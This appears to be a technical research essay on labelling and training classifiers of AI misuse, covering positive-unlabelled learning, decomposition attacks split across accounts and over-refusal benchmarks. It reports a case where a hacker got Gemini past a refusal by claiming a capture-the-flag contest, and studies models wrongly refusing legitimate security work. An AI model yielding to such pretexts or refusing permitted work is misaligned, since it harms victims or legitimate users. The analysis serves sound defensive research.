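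The same approach suits stolen keys. Engineers would group all requests made with a key into one bag and label the bag positive if investigators found that an intruder had used the key. The learner would identify kinds of request that appear on compromised keys but not on others. The owners' ordinary requests appear in both positive and negative bags, so the learner would not associate them with intrusion.

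Copying a group's label to each item in it is less dangerous when nobody uses the item-level scores. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018), a medical study, used this method, called "single instance learning". It aimed to predict patient outcomes, so a wrong label on one stretch of a recording mattered only if it made the overall prediction worse. In behaviour training, a wrong label on a single request matters directly, because the model answers or refuses each request separately.

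### Operations with no harmful request in them

The rule for bags assumes that a positive bag contains at least one positive item. Some operations contain none. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets out the difference formally. Let *h* be a harmful purpose and *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ the requests, and read the sign ⊨ as "achieves". In a case of direct harm,

*q*ᵢ ⊨ *h* for at least one *i*.

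In a decomposition attack,

(*q*₁ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₙ) ⊨ *h*, although *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

The requests achieve the harmful purpose only when combined. The benchmark also includes a harder version in which every other request is harmless and unrelated, to hide the pattern.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from one of OpenAI's threat reports, in which people seeking remote jobs under false identities had AI models draft their cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, and the deception lies in the sender's false identity.

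Because one positive item makes a bag positive, a classifier can score a bag by its highest-scoring request. Suppose an operation consists of four ordinary requests with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The bag's label is 1 and its score is 0.03, so the loss is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. Training reduces this loss most quickly by raising the score of the fourth request, although that request is no more harmful than the other three. If many honest accounts contain the same request, their labels push its score back down, and the classifier misses the operation. Either way, the classifier does not learn what made the operation harmful, because a maximum of separate scores cannot represent a combination of requests.

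The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) uses the term "collective assumption" for problems where more than one item determines the label. In one of its examples, every photograph of a traffic jam contains cars, but a single car is no evidence of a jam. For operations like these, a classifier has to examine the requests together.

### Google's capture-the-flag case

The same request can be misuse from one person and harmless from another. In a case that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025, a hacker asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then presented the task as an exercise for a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system.

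The hacker seems to have learned from this, and began many later prompts by mentioning work on a contest problem or something a player on another team had said. The hacker used this story to ask for help with phishing, exploiting particular software and email services, and web shells, which are small scripts that give an attacker remote control of a web server.

Google wrote that the same prompts from a real contestant would be "benign inquiries". It still strengthened its classifiers and Gemini itself after this and other cases.

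The two statements are compatible if Gemini learned to respond to details a contestant would not supply, such as signs that the target was a real organisation's server. They conflict if Gemini learned to treat any mention of a contest as a sign of misuse, or to refuse questions about exploits in general, because real contestants would then lose help that Google considers legitimate. Google has not described the training, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. The later prompts are the hardest to handle, because a hacker who opens a new conversation with the contest story may type exactly what a contestant would.

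### True labels and wrong refusals

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers, like other users, most often use AI models for research and troubleshooting. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive. It also wrote that the code fragments in one malware case were not inherently malicious.

Fraud gives a rough measure of the risk of over-refusal. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that people identify scams this way millions of times a month. Both groups paste scam messages into ChatGPT. If a three-to-one ratio also held among users who paste in a scam message and ask for a translation, three in four of them would be possible victims checking the message. A filter that blocked every conversation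 containing a known scam text would then mostly block the people it was meant to protect.

The problem remains even when investigators label every request correctly. Suppose 100,000 people send the same request for help with a failing HTTPS call, and 1,000 of them work for confirmed malicious operations. Investigators label those 1,000 requests "misuse" and the other 99,000, which come from legitimate users, "benign". A model that always refuses this request would still wrongly refuse 99% of the people who send it.

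A classifier trained on all 100,000 examples would give the request a score of 0.01, which is accurate and low enough to let it through. The score goes wrong when the training data have a different mix. Say that engineers keep all 1,000 confirmed examples and set them against 10,000 requests drawn at random from 100 million legitimate ones. The debugging request makes up 99,000 of the 100 million, or about 0.1%, so about ten copies turn up in the sample. The training data now contain 1,000 copies labelled "misuse" and ten labelled "benign", and the score settles at

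1,000 / 1,010 ≈ 0.99.

The classifier would now block nearly every programmer with this problem, although nobody mislabelled anything. Behaviour training can fail in the same way.

Engineers can correct the mix, but that only brings the score back to 0.01. The classifier can't separate the 1,000 from the 99,000 because the request doesn't include who is asking or what they will do with the answer.

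### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal also happens when the text labeled harmful really is harmful. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), strengthening a model's refusals of harmful prompts can make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. If refusals spread this way, training a model directly to refuse harmless-looking requests should cause at least as much over-refusal, though this is an inference and not a result from the paper.

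The best-known tests of over-refusal, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest has become too easy for recent models. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent every prompt from these and other collections once to each of six models: Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash. An answer counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from different companies agreed it was one. The study separately counted requests that a company's own classifier stopped before the model finished answering. Only Opus 5 had many of these.

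| Test | Prompts | Refusals written by the model, lowest to highest of six | Opus 5: written by the model | Opus 5: stopped by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 191 | 59.7–98.4% | 59.7% | 34.6% |

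On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 users would have had 23.6% of harmless prompts refused or blocked, almost three-quarters of them by the classifier. A developer who sees over-refusal rise after training on confirmed misuse cases would therefore need to check both the model and the classifier, since retraining the model cannot fix the classifier's blocks.

These tests check for mistakes on prompts that sound dangerous but that somebody has judged harmless. The HTTPS question from ScopeCreep doesn't sound dangerous, so a model that had learned to refuse it could still do well on XSTest. A developer who trains on attackers' ordinary requests should therefore also test the model on ordinary debugging, translation and office work.

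Some over-refusal seems avoidable. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 older open-weight models. The share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and was almost unrelated to how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic prompts (a correlation of −0.032). Airavata-7B refused the largest share of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. Qwen's results do show that a model can have low rates of both errors on such tests, but not that it could tell a malicious user from a legitimate one when both send the same text.

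The most relevant evidence is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which collected 2,390 prompts that students wrote during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where they protect live computer systems from professional hackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%) and Llama 3.3 least often (6.6%). The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The study detected refusals by matching phrases and also counted vague, unhelpful answers, so the rates of outright refusal were lower.

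The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed such remarks from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the remarks themselves caused some of the refusals. The models refused 50% of requests that both stated authorisation and contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

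Campbell and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that models may have learned to treat claims of authority as a trick because attackers often make false ones. The study did not examine the models' training data, so this is a guess. But the capture-the-flag case would supply training examples of this kind, since a confirmed attacker falsely claimed to be taking part in a contest. A model trained to refuse requests that came with that claim would also refuse students who really were taking part in one.

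### Repairing the labels

The simplest way to reduce over-refusal is to label only the requests that are harmful on their face. Engineers might keep the ScopeCreep request for a Telegram alert about new victims and discard the one about an HTTPS problem. The request to exclude folders from antivirus scanning is harder to classify, since honest programmers also do this when scanning slows down their work.

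This method greatly reduces the risk of over-refusal, but it also loses most of the information the investigation added, because an investigation is most informative about requests that look innocent, and the method discards those. A grader could have labelled the Telegram request from its text alone. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, so more examples of that kind would mostly train a model to do what it already does.

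Engineers could instead keep the ordinary requests and add copies of each from legitimate users, labelled "benign". One legitimate copy for each attacker's copy gives a score of 0.5, which is still 50 times too high in the HTTPS example. Reaching the correct score of 0.01 takes 99 legitimate copies for each attacker's copy. That prevents the over-refusal but doesn't teach the classifier how to catch the attackers.

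A model learns more from pairs of malicious and legitimate requests when the surrounding conversations differ. If an attacker asks about a flaw in a hospital's server and a contestant asks about the same flaw in a practice machine, the model could learn to base its response on the target. Attackers can then describe the hospital's server as a practice machine. The legitimate copies are also hard to obtain. Engineers have to take them from other users' conversations, which nobody has investigated, or write them by hand and hope that they resemble what real users send.

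#### Judging requests together

A third approach is to label the operation as a whole and train a system that examines many requests at once, so that individual requests don't inherit the operation's label. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour in its own investigations rather than isolated interactions. Following one account over time would help with an actor who does everything from that account, but not with ScopeCreep, whose accounts each held only one conversation.

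Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across accounts. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the conversation so far into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar conversations get similar lists.
3. It puts the conversation in a cluster with the most similar ones, whichever accounts they came from.
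4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most relevant ones together and decides whether to block the request.

Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none of them would have triggered alone. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated hacking campaigns split across accounts and hidden among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor detected the campaigns about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors and added a negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

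Its advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and at a large company harmless requests probably outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to 1. Similar requests can also come from harmless users. Two hundred students in the same hacking contest would send closely related requests from separate accounts within a few hours, much as a coordinated attacker would. Any such system must also store and compare the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, and it may answer several parts of an attack before it detects the pattern.

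#### Checking who is asking

Verifying users supplies one of the facts missing from the text of a request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on October 6, 2026, loosens the company's cyber safeguards for approved users in three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and is open to individuals. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access covers testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

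Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Nearly all participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Users on the free plan aren't eligible, which excludes students who can't pay. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still be refused or blocked when doing permitted work.

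Verification cannot establish what a person will do. Anthropic reported in September that one criminal claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while breaking into and extorting them. The program invites people who hunt for such rewards to apply. A stolen key would also be more useful to a hacker like GTG-50029 if it belonged to a verified customer. Anthropic reduces that risk by requiring participants to replace keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

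The program can also lead a developer to treat unverified users as suspects. Verification gives a developer good reason to help the people who pass, but hardly any reason to refuse ordinary requests from the rest. In the example of 100,000 people with the HTTPS problem, suppose that 30,000 of the legitimate users and 10 of the attackers pass verification. About one in 3,000 verified users is then an attacker. The unverified group consists of 990 attackers and 69,000 legitimate users, so refusing all of them would still be wrong 98.6% of the time.

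### When severity outweighs frequency

So far the count has treated every mistake as equal. A developer may reasonably refuse a request that is almost always innocent if the rare exception is terrible enough. Let *p* be the share of people sending a request who are malicious, *b* the average harm that a refusal prevents when the sender is malicious, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Refusing does more good than harm when

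*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *b* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the HTTPS example, *p* is 0.01, so *b* must be more than 99 times *c*. If a refusal costs a programmer $10 worth of time, refusing an attacker must prevent more than $990 of harm.

Even a small chance of preventing a large loss can justify refusing. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from a single data theft. If refusing one request had a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $2 million loss, *b* would be $2,000 and the developer should refuse, but if the chance were one in 10,000, *b* would be $200 and the developer should answer. Refusing to help with an HTTPS call has almost no chance of preventing the loss, since the attacker can ask another model or search the web. The decision therefore depends on whether the model supplies something the attacker needs and would struggle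 to get elsewhere.

The case for refusing is strongest when both the damage and the difficulty are extreme. Suppose one in a million people asking about a laboratory technique wants it for a weapon, and each refusal costs a legitimate scientist $100. The threshold is then about $100 million. If refusing the malicious asker had a 1% chance of preventing an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion, *b* would be $10 billion, or 100 times the threshold. The developer should therefore refuse, even though almost everyone asking is innocent. Anthropic follows similar reasoning when it forbids mass data destruction in every tier of its verification program, however trustworthy the user.

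When legitimate users have a lot at stake, *c* is much larger. The students in the defence competition needed help while hackers were attacking their systems, and a hospital's security staff in the same position could lose far more than $10 worth of time. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, while defenders often have to use the tools their employer approves. Refusing a security request can therefore have a small *b* and a large *c*.

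Even when refusing is right, the label for the request should stay at *p*. In the laboratory example, *p* is one in a million, and the developer refuses because of *b* and *c*. Labeling the request "misuse" sets *p* to 1 and teaches the model that the scientists asking are attackers. It also makes the decision harder to revise. If the technique later appears in every textbook, *b* falls to almost nothing, and a developer who kept the three numbers separate can start answering at once. A model trained on the "misuse" label will keep refusing until someone retrains it.

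## When undetected misuse is counted as benign

In the HTTPS example, investigators had found all 1,000 attackers, and the other 99,000 people were legitimate. A real developer knows only about the attackers it has caught. Everyone else's traffic goes into the unlabelled pool, which mixes benign use with undetected misuse. For example, after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, the shooter carried on through other accounts, which stayed in the pool until someone connected them to the shooter.

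The fourth premise of the argument for training on confirmed cases is that unconfirmed traffic is benign. Engineers can adopt this premise without noticing, because ordinary training needs benign examples and unconfirmed traffic is the obvious place to get them. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) call it the simplest and most naive assumption available. They think people make it because it lets them use standard methods.

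Positive-unlabelled learning does not assume that cases without a confirmed label are benign. It trains on some known positives (here, confirmed misuse) and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Medical records have the same form. They list diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may have the disease and never have seen a doctor.

### What a classifier learns from confirmed cases

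Let *x* be all the information the classifier receives about an account. Let *y* = 1 if the account is truly used for misuse, and *s* = 1 if investigators have confirmed the misuse. (Earlier formulas used *s* for a classifier's score, which is *g* from here on.) The developer observes *x* and *s* but not *y*.

Investigators could confirm a legitimate account by mistake, but suppose that they never do. They then confirm an account only if it is misuse and they catch it. The chance of this is the probability that the account is misuse, multiplied by the detection propensity, which is the probability that investigators detect and confirm a given instance of real misuse. Writing the detection propensity as *e*(*x*) gives

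P(*s*=1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · P(*y*=1 | *x*).

A classifier trained to treat unconfirmed accounts as benign estimates the probability that an account is both engaged in misuse and caught by investigators. Where detection is poor, its score is low even if misuse is common.

### Dividing by the detection rate

The simplest way forward is to assume that investigators are equally likely to catch every instance of misuse, so that *e*(*x*) is a constant, *c* (unrelated to the cost of refusing a legitimate user, which had the same letter). Researchers call this "selected completely at random". Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that under this assumption

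P(*y*=1 | *x*) = P(*s*=1 | *x*) / *c*.

Suppose a classifier can't tell 1,000 accounts apart, and 500 of them are misuse, of which investigators have confirmed 100. Naive training counts the other 900 accounts as benign, so it gives every account a score of 100/1,000, or 10%. Investigators caught 100 of the 500 misuse accounts, so *c* = 0.2, and dividing 10% by 0.2 gives the true rate of 50%.

The correction divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. A developer who only wants a list of the most suspicious accounts for human review doesn't need it, but it matters when the developer uses the score as a probability. By the earlier rule for weighing severity against frequency, refusing at a probability of 10% is justified only if refusing a malicious user prevents more than nine times the harm that refusing a legitimate user causes. At 50%, it only has to prevent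 more than one times that harm.

The same assumption gives a label for each unconfirmed account. Its probability of being misuse is

((1 − *c*)/*c*) · *g*/(1 − *g*),

where *g* is the naive score. In the example this is 4 × 0.10/0.90, or about 0.44, which is right, since 400 of the 900 unconfirmed accounts are misuse. Elkan and Noto enter each unlabelled example into the training data twice, here once as misuse with a weight of 0.44 and once as benign with a weight of 0.56.

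### Where the detection rate comes from

A real developer would know about the 100 confirmed accounts but not about the 500, and so would have to estimate *c*. Elkan and Noto offer three estimates, all based on the naive classifier's scores for a held-out set of accounts:

- the average score of the confirmed cases
- the total score of the confirmed cases divided by the total score of all cases
- the highest score of any case.

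All three methods rely on the same reasoning. If an account is certain to be misuse, its probability of confirmation is *c*, so a well-trained naive classifier gives it a score of *c*. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives. The first method estimated *c* at 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

The correction works only if the confirmed cases look unlike anything a legitimate user would do, which is called separability. The ScopeCreep developer's HTTPS question doesn't meet this condition at all, and neither do the 1,000 similar accounts. Those accounts all score 0.10, so each of the three methods estimates *c* as 0.10. The correction would then give every account a misuse probability of 0.10/0.10, or 100%, including the 500 legitimate ones.

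A safer source is a random audit, in which the developer picks accounts at random and investigates each one thoroughly, whether or not it looks suspicious. If 25 of 50 audited accounts were misuse, the base rate would be about 50%, which implies 500 misuse accounts and *c* = 0.2. An audit needs many more accounts when misuse is rare. Investigators also have to recognise misuse when they see it, and one who was shown only the account with the HTTPS question would probably have cleared it.

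### Building the correction into training

Engineers can also correct the loss function instead of the finished scores. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from a formula that earlier researchers had developed. It takes the base rate, *π*, as known:

loss = *πA* − *πB* + *C*.

Here *A* is the average loss on confirmed cases when labelled "misuse", *B* is the average loss on the same cases when labelled "benign", and *C* is the average loss on all traffic when labelled "benign".

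The term *πA* pushes the scores of misuse up. *C* pushes every score down, including those of the share *π* of traffic that is really misuse. Subtracting *πB* corrects for this, using the confirmed cases to represent all misuse. The difference, *C* − *πB*, estimates the part of the loss that comes from legitimate accounts.

In the example, *π* is 0.5 and every account gets the same score, *g*. With cross-entropy,

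loss = −0.5 ln *g* + 0.5 ln(1 − *g*) − ln(1 − *g*) = −0.5 ln *g* − 0.5 ln(1 − *g*),

which is smallest at *g* = 0.5. Training therefore arrives at the true figure without anyone having to divide by *c* afterwards.

The formula fails when the classifier is large enough to memorise its training data. Real accounts always differ in some detail, so a big network could learn to recognise the 100 confirmed ones individually and give them 0.999, while giving all the others 0.001. *B* would then be about 6.91 and *C* about 0.69, so *C* − *πB* would be about −2.76. The loss on legitimate accounts can't be negative, but training would keep pushing the number down, and the network would learn nothing about the other 400 misuse accounts.

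Kiryo and colleagues stop this by not letting that part fall below zero:

loss = *πA* + max(0, *C* − *πB*).

They tested both versions on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images, and compared them with an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives. On new images, the original version did better than the ordinary classifier early in training but worse by the end. The non-negative version finished with the lowest loss of the three. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts this kind of loss to data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

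The repair addresses only memorisation. Both versions still require the base rate and the assumption that confirmed cases are a representative sample of all misuse.

### When some misuse is easier to catch

Developers look harder for some kinds of misuse than for others, so assuming a single detection rate is unrealistic. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts of kind A and 1,000 of kind B, and half of each kind involve misuse. The classifier can tell the two kinds apart but can't tell misuse from legitimate use within either kind. Investigators catch 50% of the misuse in kind A but only 2% in kind B.

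| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly misuse | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmed | 250 | 10 |
| Naive score | 25% | 1% |
| After the pooled correction | 96% | 4% |
| True probability | 50% | 50% |

Across both kinds, investigators have caught 260 of 1,000 instances of misuse, so *c* = 0.26. Dividing the naive scores by 0.26 raises 25% to 96% and 1% to 4%. If a developer then banned every account with a probability above 50%, it would ban all 500 legitimate users of kind A and none of the 500 malicious users of kind B. Before the division, the same rule would have banned nobody.

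The error is hard to notice because the total is correct. The corrected scores imply about 962 misuse accounts of kind A and 38 of kind B, which add up to the true 1,000. A developer who checked the total against a random audit would miss the error unless the audit counted the two kinds separately.

The naive scores can also rank the kinds in the wrong order. If only 10% of the kind A accounts were misuse, investigators would confirm 50 of them, for a naive score of 5%. Kind A would still rank above kind B, even though kind B would contain five times as much misuse.

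Something similar happens on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 posts at random and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all among the ten harmful posts of types it mostly detects automatically, such as sexual images. The other 17 were of types that depend on human review, such as threats and rudeness, and Bluesky had labelled none of them.

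The pooled detection rate is 6/27, or 0.22. Dividing each group's count of detected posts by this rate would suggest 27 harmful posts of the automated kinds, where the researchers found ten, and none of the human-reviewed kinds, where they found 17. The second estimate would be zero whatever rate was used, because moderators detected none of those posts. The numbers are small, and if moderators caught 10% of the human-reviewed kinds, they would still miss all 17 about one time in six. But even 10% is far below the six in ten detected among the automated kinds.

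Singh and colleagues also found that Bluesky labels some harmless posts as harmful. In a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts, they agreed that 83.7% were harmful, but among posts labelled "rude" they agreed on only 50.9%. Most of the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the rest of the thread, so some of these disagreements may be the researchers' mistakes.

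### Why more confirmed cases don't settle it

Knowing the detection rate for each kind would solve the problem, since 0.25/0.50 and 0.01/0.02 both give 50%. But the developer observes only the product of the detection rate and the share of misuse. In the first example that product is 0.10, and many pairs fit it:

| Detection rate | Share of the accounts that are misuse |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
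| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

These pairs all predict the same confirmations. Ten times as many accounts would give a more precise estimate of the 0.10 but would not help show which row is correct. Statisticians say the base rate is "not identifiable" from such data.

The first row is the naive assumption that investigators catch all misuse. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that this assumption always fits the data perfectly, so a developer can't discover that it is wrong by checking how well the classifier predicts which cases are confirmed.

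Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, work out by how much. They studied firms in the Greek energy market, where audits have confirmed some fraud but have not cleared the other firms. Let *η* be the share of fraud that goes unconfirmed (so *η* = 1 − *c*), and let *q* be the highest confirmation rate in any group of similar firms. If the riskiest firms are fraudulent with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, then

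1 − *q*/(1 − *δ*) ≤ *η* ≤ 1 − *q*,

except that *η* can't be less than zero.

For the 1,000 similar accounts, *q* is 0.10. If the developer knows nothing else, *η* can be anything from 0 to 0.9. If an expert is sure that at least half of the accounts are misuse, *δ* is 0.5 and *η* is between 0.8 and 0.9, so between 500 and 1,000 accounts are misuse. If the developer assumes that the most suspicious accounts are certainly misuse, *δ* is zero and *η* is exactly 0.9. This answer is precise but wrong, and Elkan and Noto's estimates were wrong in the same example because they relied on the same assumption.

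### What other methods assume instead

Every method that estimates the base rate from confirmed and unlabelled cases needs an extra assumption. In their survey, Bekker and Davis rank the usual assumptions by strength. The strongest is that positives and negatives never look alike. A weaker one requires only an "anchor set", a recognisable group of cases that are all positive. For example, if every account that uploads a certain piece of malware's source code belongs to a criminal, and investigators have confirmed 20% of those accounts, then *c*, the share of positives that are confirmed, is 0.2.

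An anchor set for AI misuse would probably give too high a detection rate, because whatever makes the accounts in it certain to be misuse also makes them easy to catch. If those accounts resembled kind A, the developer would estimate *c* at 0.5, which would give the right answer for kind A but put kind B at 2%.

#### Letting the detection rate vary

If the developer knows *e*(*x*) for each kind, the survey gives a way to weight the training data. Each confirmed case counts as misuse with a weight of 1/*e*(*x*) and as benign with a weight of 1 − 1/*e*(*x*), which is negative. Unconfirmed cases count as benign with a weight of 1.

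For kind B, *e*(*x*) is 0.02, so each confirmed case counts as 50 cases of misuse and −49 benign ones. The ten confirmed accounts count as 500 cases of misuse, and the benign total is 990 − 490 = 500, so the classifier learns the true misuse rate of 50%.

But this result depends on ten accounts and one estimated rate. If the developer estimated the rate at 1% instead of 2%, the same ten accounts would count as 1,000 cases of misuse and the benign total would be zero. If the rate stayed at 2% but investigators had happened to catch 15 accounts, the share of misuse would be 75%.

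The detection rate is rarely known, so Bekker and Davis propose estimating it together with the share of misuse. They assume that detection depends only on certain known features, which for a developer might be the user's language and which product they use. The detection rate is then constant within each combination of these features, so the developer could apply the simple correction separately to each group. But determining a group's rate requires cases from that group that are certain to be misuse. Bekker and Davis's algorithm, SAR-EM, relaxes that requirement by alternating between estimating which accounts are involved in misuse and estimating how often misuse is detected. It also lowers the estimated detection rates slightly at each step, because otherwise it could converge on a solution in which all misuse is detected.

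This could work where detection differs by language because the developer has few reviewers who speak certain languages. It would not help where detection depends on how innocent the misuse looks, because the features that make an account look innocent also determine whether it is misuse.

The survey describes another assumption for such cases, the "probabilistic gap", which holds that positives are harder to detect the more they resemble negatives. Under this assumption, the scores still rank cases correctly even though the probabilities are wrong. The assumption fits ScopeCreep's mixture of obvious and innocent-looking requests fairly well. It does not allow for cases like kinds A and B, which contain equal shares of misuse but have very different detection rates.

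#### Work since 2025

Newer methods still depend on assumptions, though different ones. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* replaces estimated detection rates with a new assumption about how positives are labelled. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) describes an earlier model in which labelled and unlabelled positives can differ, but only in ways that fit a simple linear formula. The paper's own model allows more flexibility in how positives differ from all other cases, but it goes back to assuming random labelling.

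*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses confidence scores for the labelled cases. This approach is promising for misuse data, because investigators could record their confidence in each case. But even perfect scores for confirmed accounts would give no information about kinds of misuse that investigators have never confirmed.

The usual starting assumption is still that positive cases are labelled at random. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls this the most widely used constraint and the most restrictive. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, drop another common assumption, that the learner knows the base rate, and prove bounds on how many labelled and unlabelled examples it then needs. These bounds can help a developer plan how much data to collect, but the developer still has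 to judge how the misuse cases came to be confirmed.

### Results from fraud, security and AI monitoring

No published study appears to have applied these corrections to a developer's confirmed cases of language-model misuse. The evidence comes from neighbouring problems.

Bourazas and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, because in their simulations they knew which cases were hidden. Each simulated dataset had 400 firms, 45 of them fraudulent. They recorded 30 of the frauds and hid the other 15 at random, so *η* was one-third.

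The researchers' model estimated *η* at 0.187 on average and found about seven hidden frauds instead of 15. Its 80% intervals for *η* contained the true value only 47% of the time. The model seems to have learned little about *η* from the labels. In a smaller example with the same true rate, the researchers gave it a starting guess that averaged 0.238, and the data moved its estimate only to 0.230.

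The correction had almost no effect on the ranking. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent firm ranks above a randomly chosen honest one, was 0.949 without the correction and 0.948 with it. The probabilities improved slightly. The average log loss on the hidden frauds fell from 2.28 to 2.00, which is like raising a typical hidden fraud's probability from 10% to 14%.

The researchers then hid the least suspicious frauds first, which is closer to what happens with AI misuse. When the model used only the firms' own figures, its AUC for hidden frauds fell from 0.763 to 0.578, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. When it could also use the network of links between firms, the AUC fell less, from 0.854 to 0.721.

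This suggests that developers should give classifiers information about how accounts are connected, such as the shared hosting that tied 70 fake news sites to one operator. But the simulation made the network's task easier, because whether a fraud stayed hidden depended only on the firm's own figures. A malicious user who opens a new account for every conversation also hides the links between accounts.

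The non-negative loss did worst in the random-hiding simulation, with an AUC of 0.565, even though the researchers gave it the true base rate. They suggest that 30 labelled frauds may have been too few.

In computer security, *Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems* (2017) addressed malware hidden among apps that researchers had assumed were benign. It assumed that analysts discover malware at random. *Botcha* (2021), which looks for malicious bots on shopping sites, considers random labelling unlikely in practice. Its labelled examples are human visitors, whom a site can recognise when they buy something or pass a CAPTCHA test, and people who buy things are not typical of all visitors. Two changes that made the method rely less on random labelling also made it better at identifying people. An overview, *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU)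 Learning in Cybersecurity* (2024), describes a model called PILOT that found previously unnoticed software vulnerabilities, including a critical one in Python's tarfile module.

Two studies come closer to language-model misuse. *VLMGuard* (2024) looks for malicious prompts among unlabelled user prompts to models that accept images and text. It treats these user prompts as mostly benign with a small malicious share, but it has no confirmed cases to learn from.

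*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that watch AI agents for unsafe actions. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the monitors' alarms were false. The researchers wanted human reviewers to see the most likely false alarms first, so they treated safe behaviour as the positive class. The known positives are safe runs that the monitor let through, and the hidden positives are safe runs that it flagged.

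The labelled positives, which are known safe examples, are therefore unrepresentative by design, because the monitor accepted all of them and rejected every case the researchers hoped to find. To compensate, the method shifts these examples towards the boundary where the monitor starts raising alarms. With a budget to review 5% of the alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method. Its AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.64, 5 to 17 percentage points higher than the scores of eight existing methods. A random order would score about 0.4 to 0.6, roughly the share of alarms that are false, so a reviewer using the new method would still see many genuine alarms.

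### Test sets with undetected misuse in them

Undetected misuse also distorts the tests that developers use to choose between classifiers. Suppose a test set has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 involve misuse, but only 20 of those are confirmed. Classifier A flags exactly the 100 misuse accounts. Classifier B has learned to imitate the existing detection system and flags only the 20 confirmed ones. Because the other 80 are labeled benign, the test counts them as false positives for A and gives B a perfect score.

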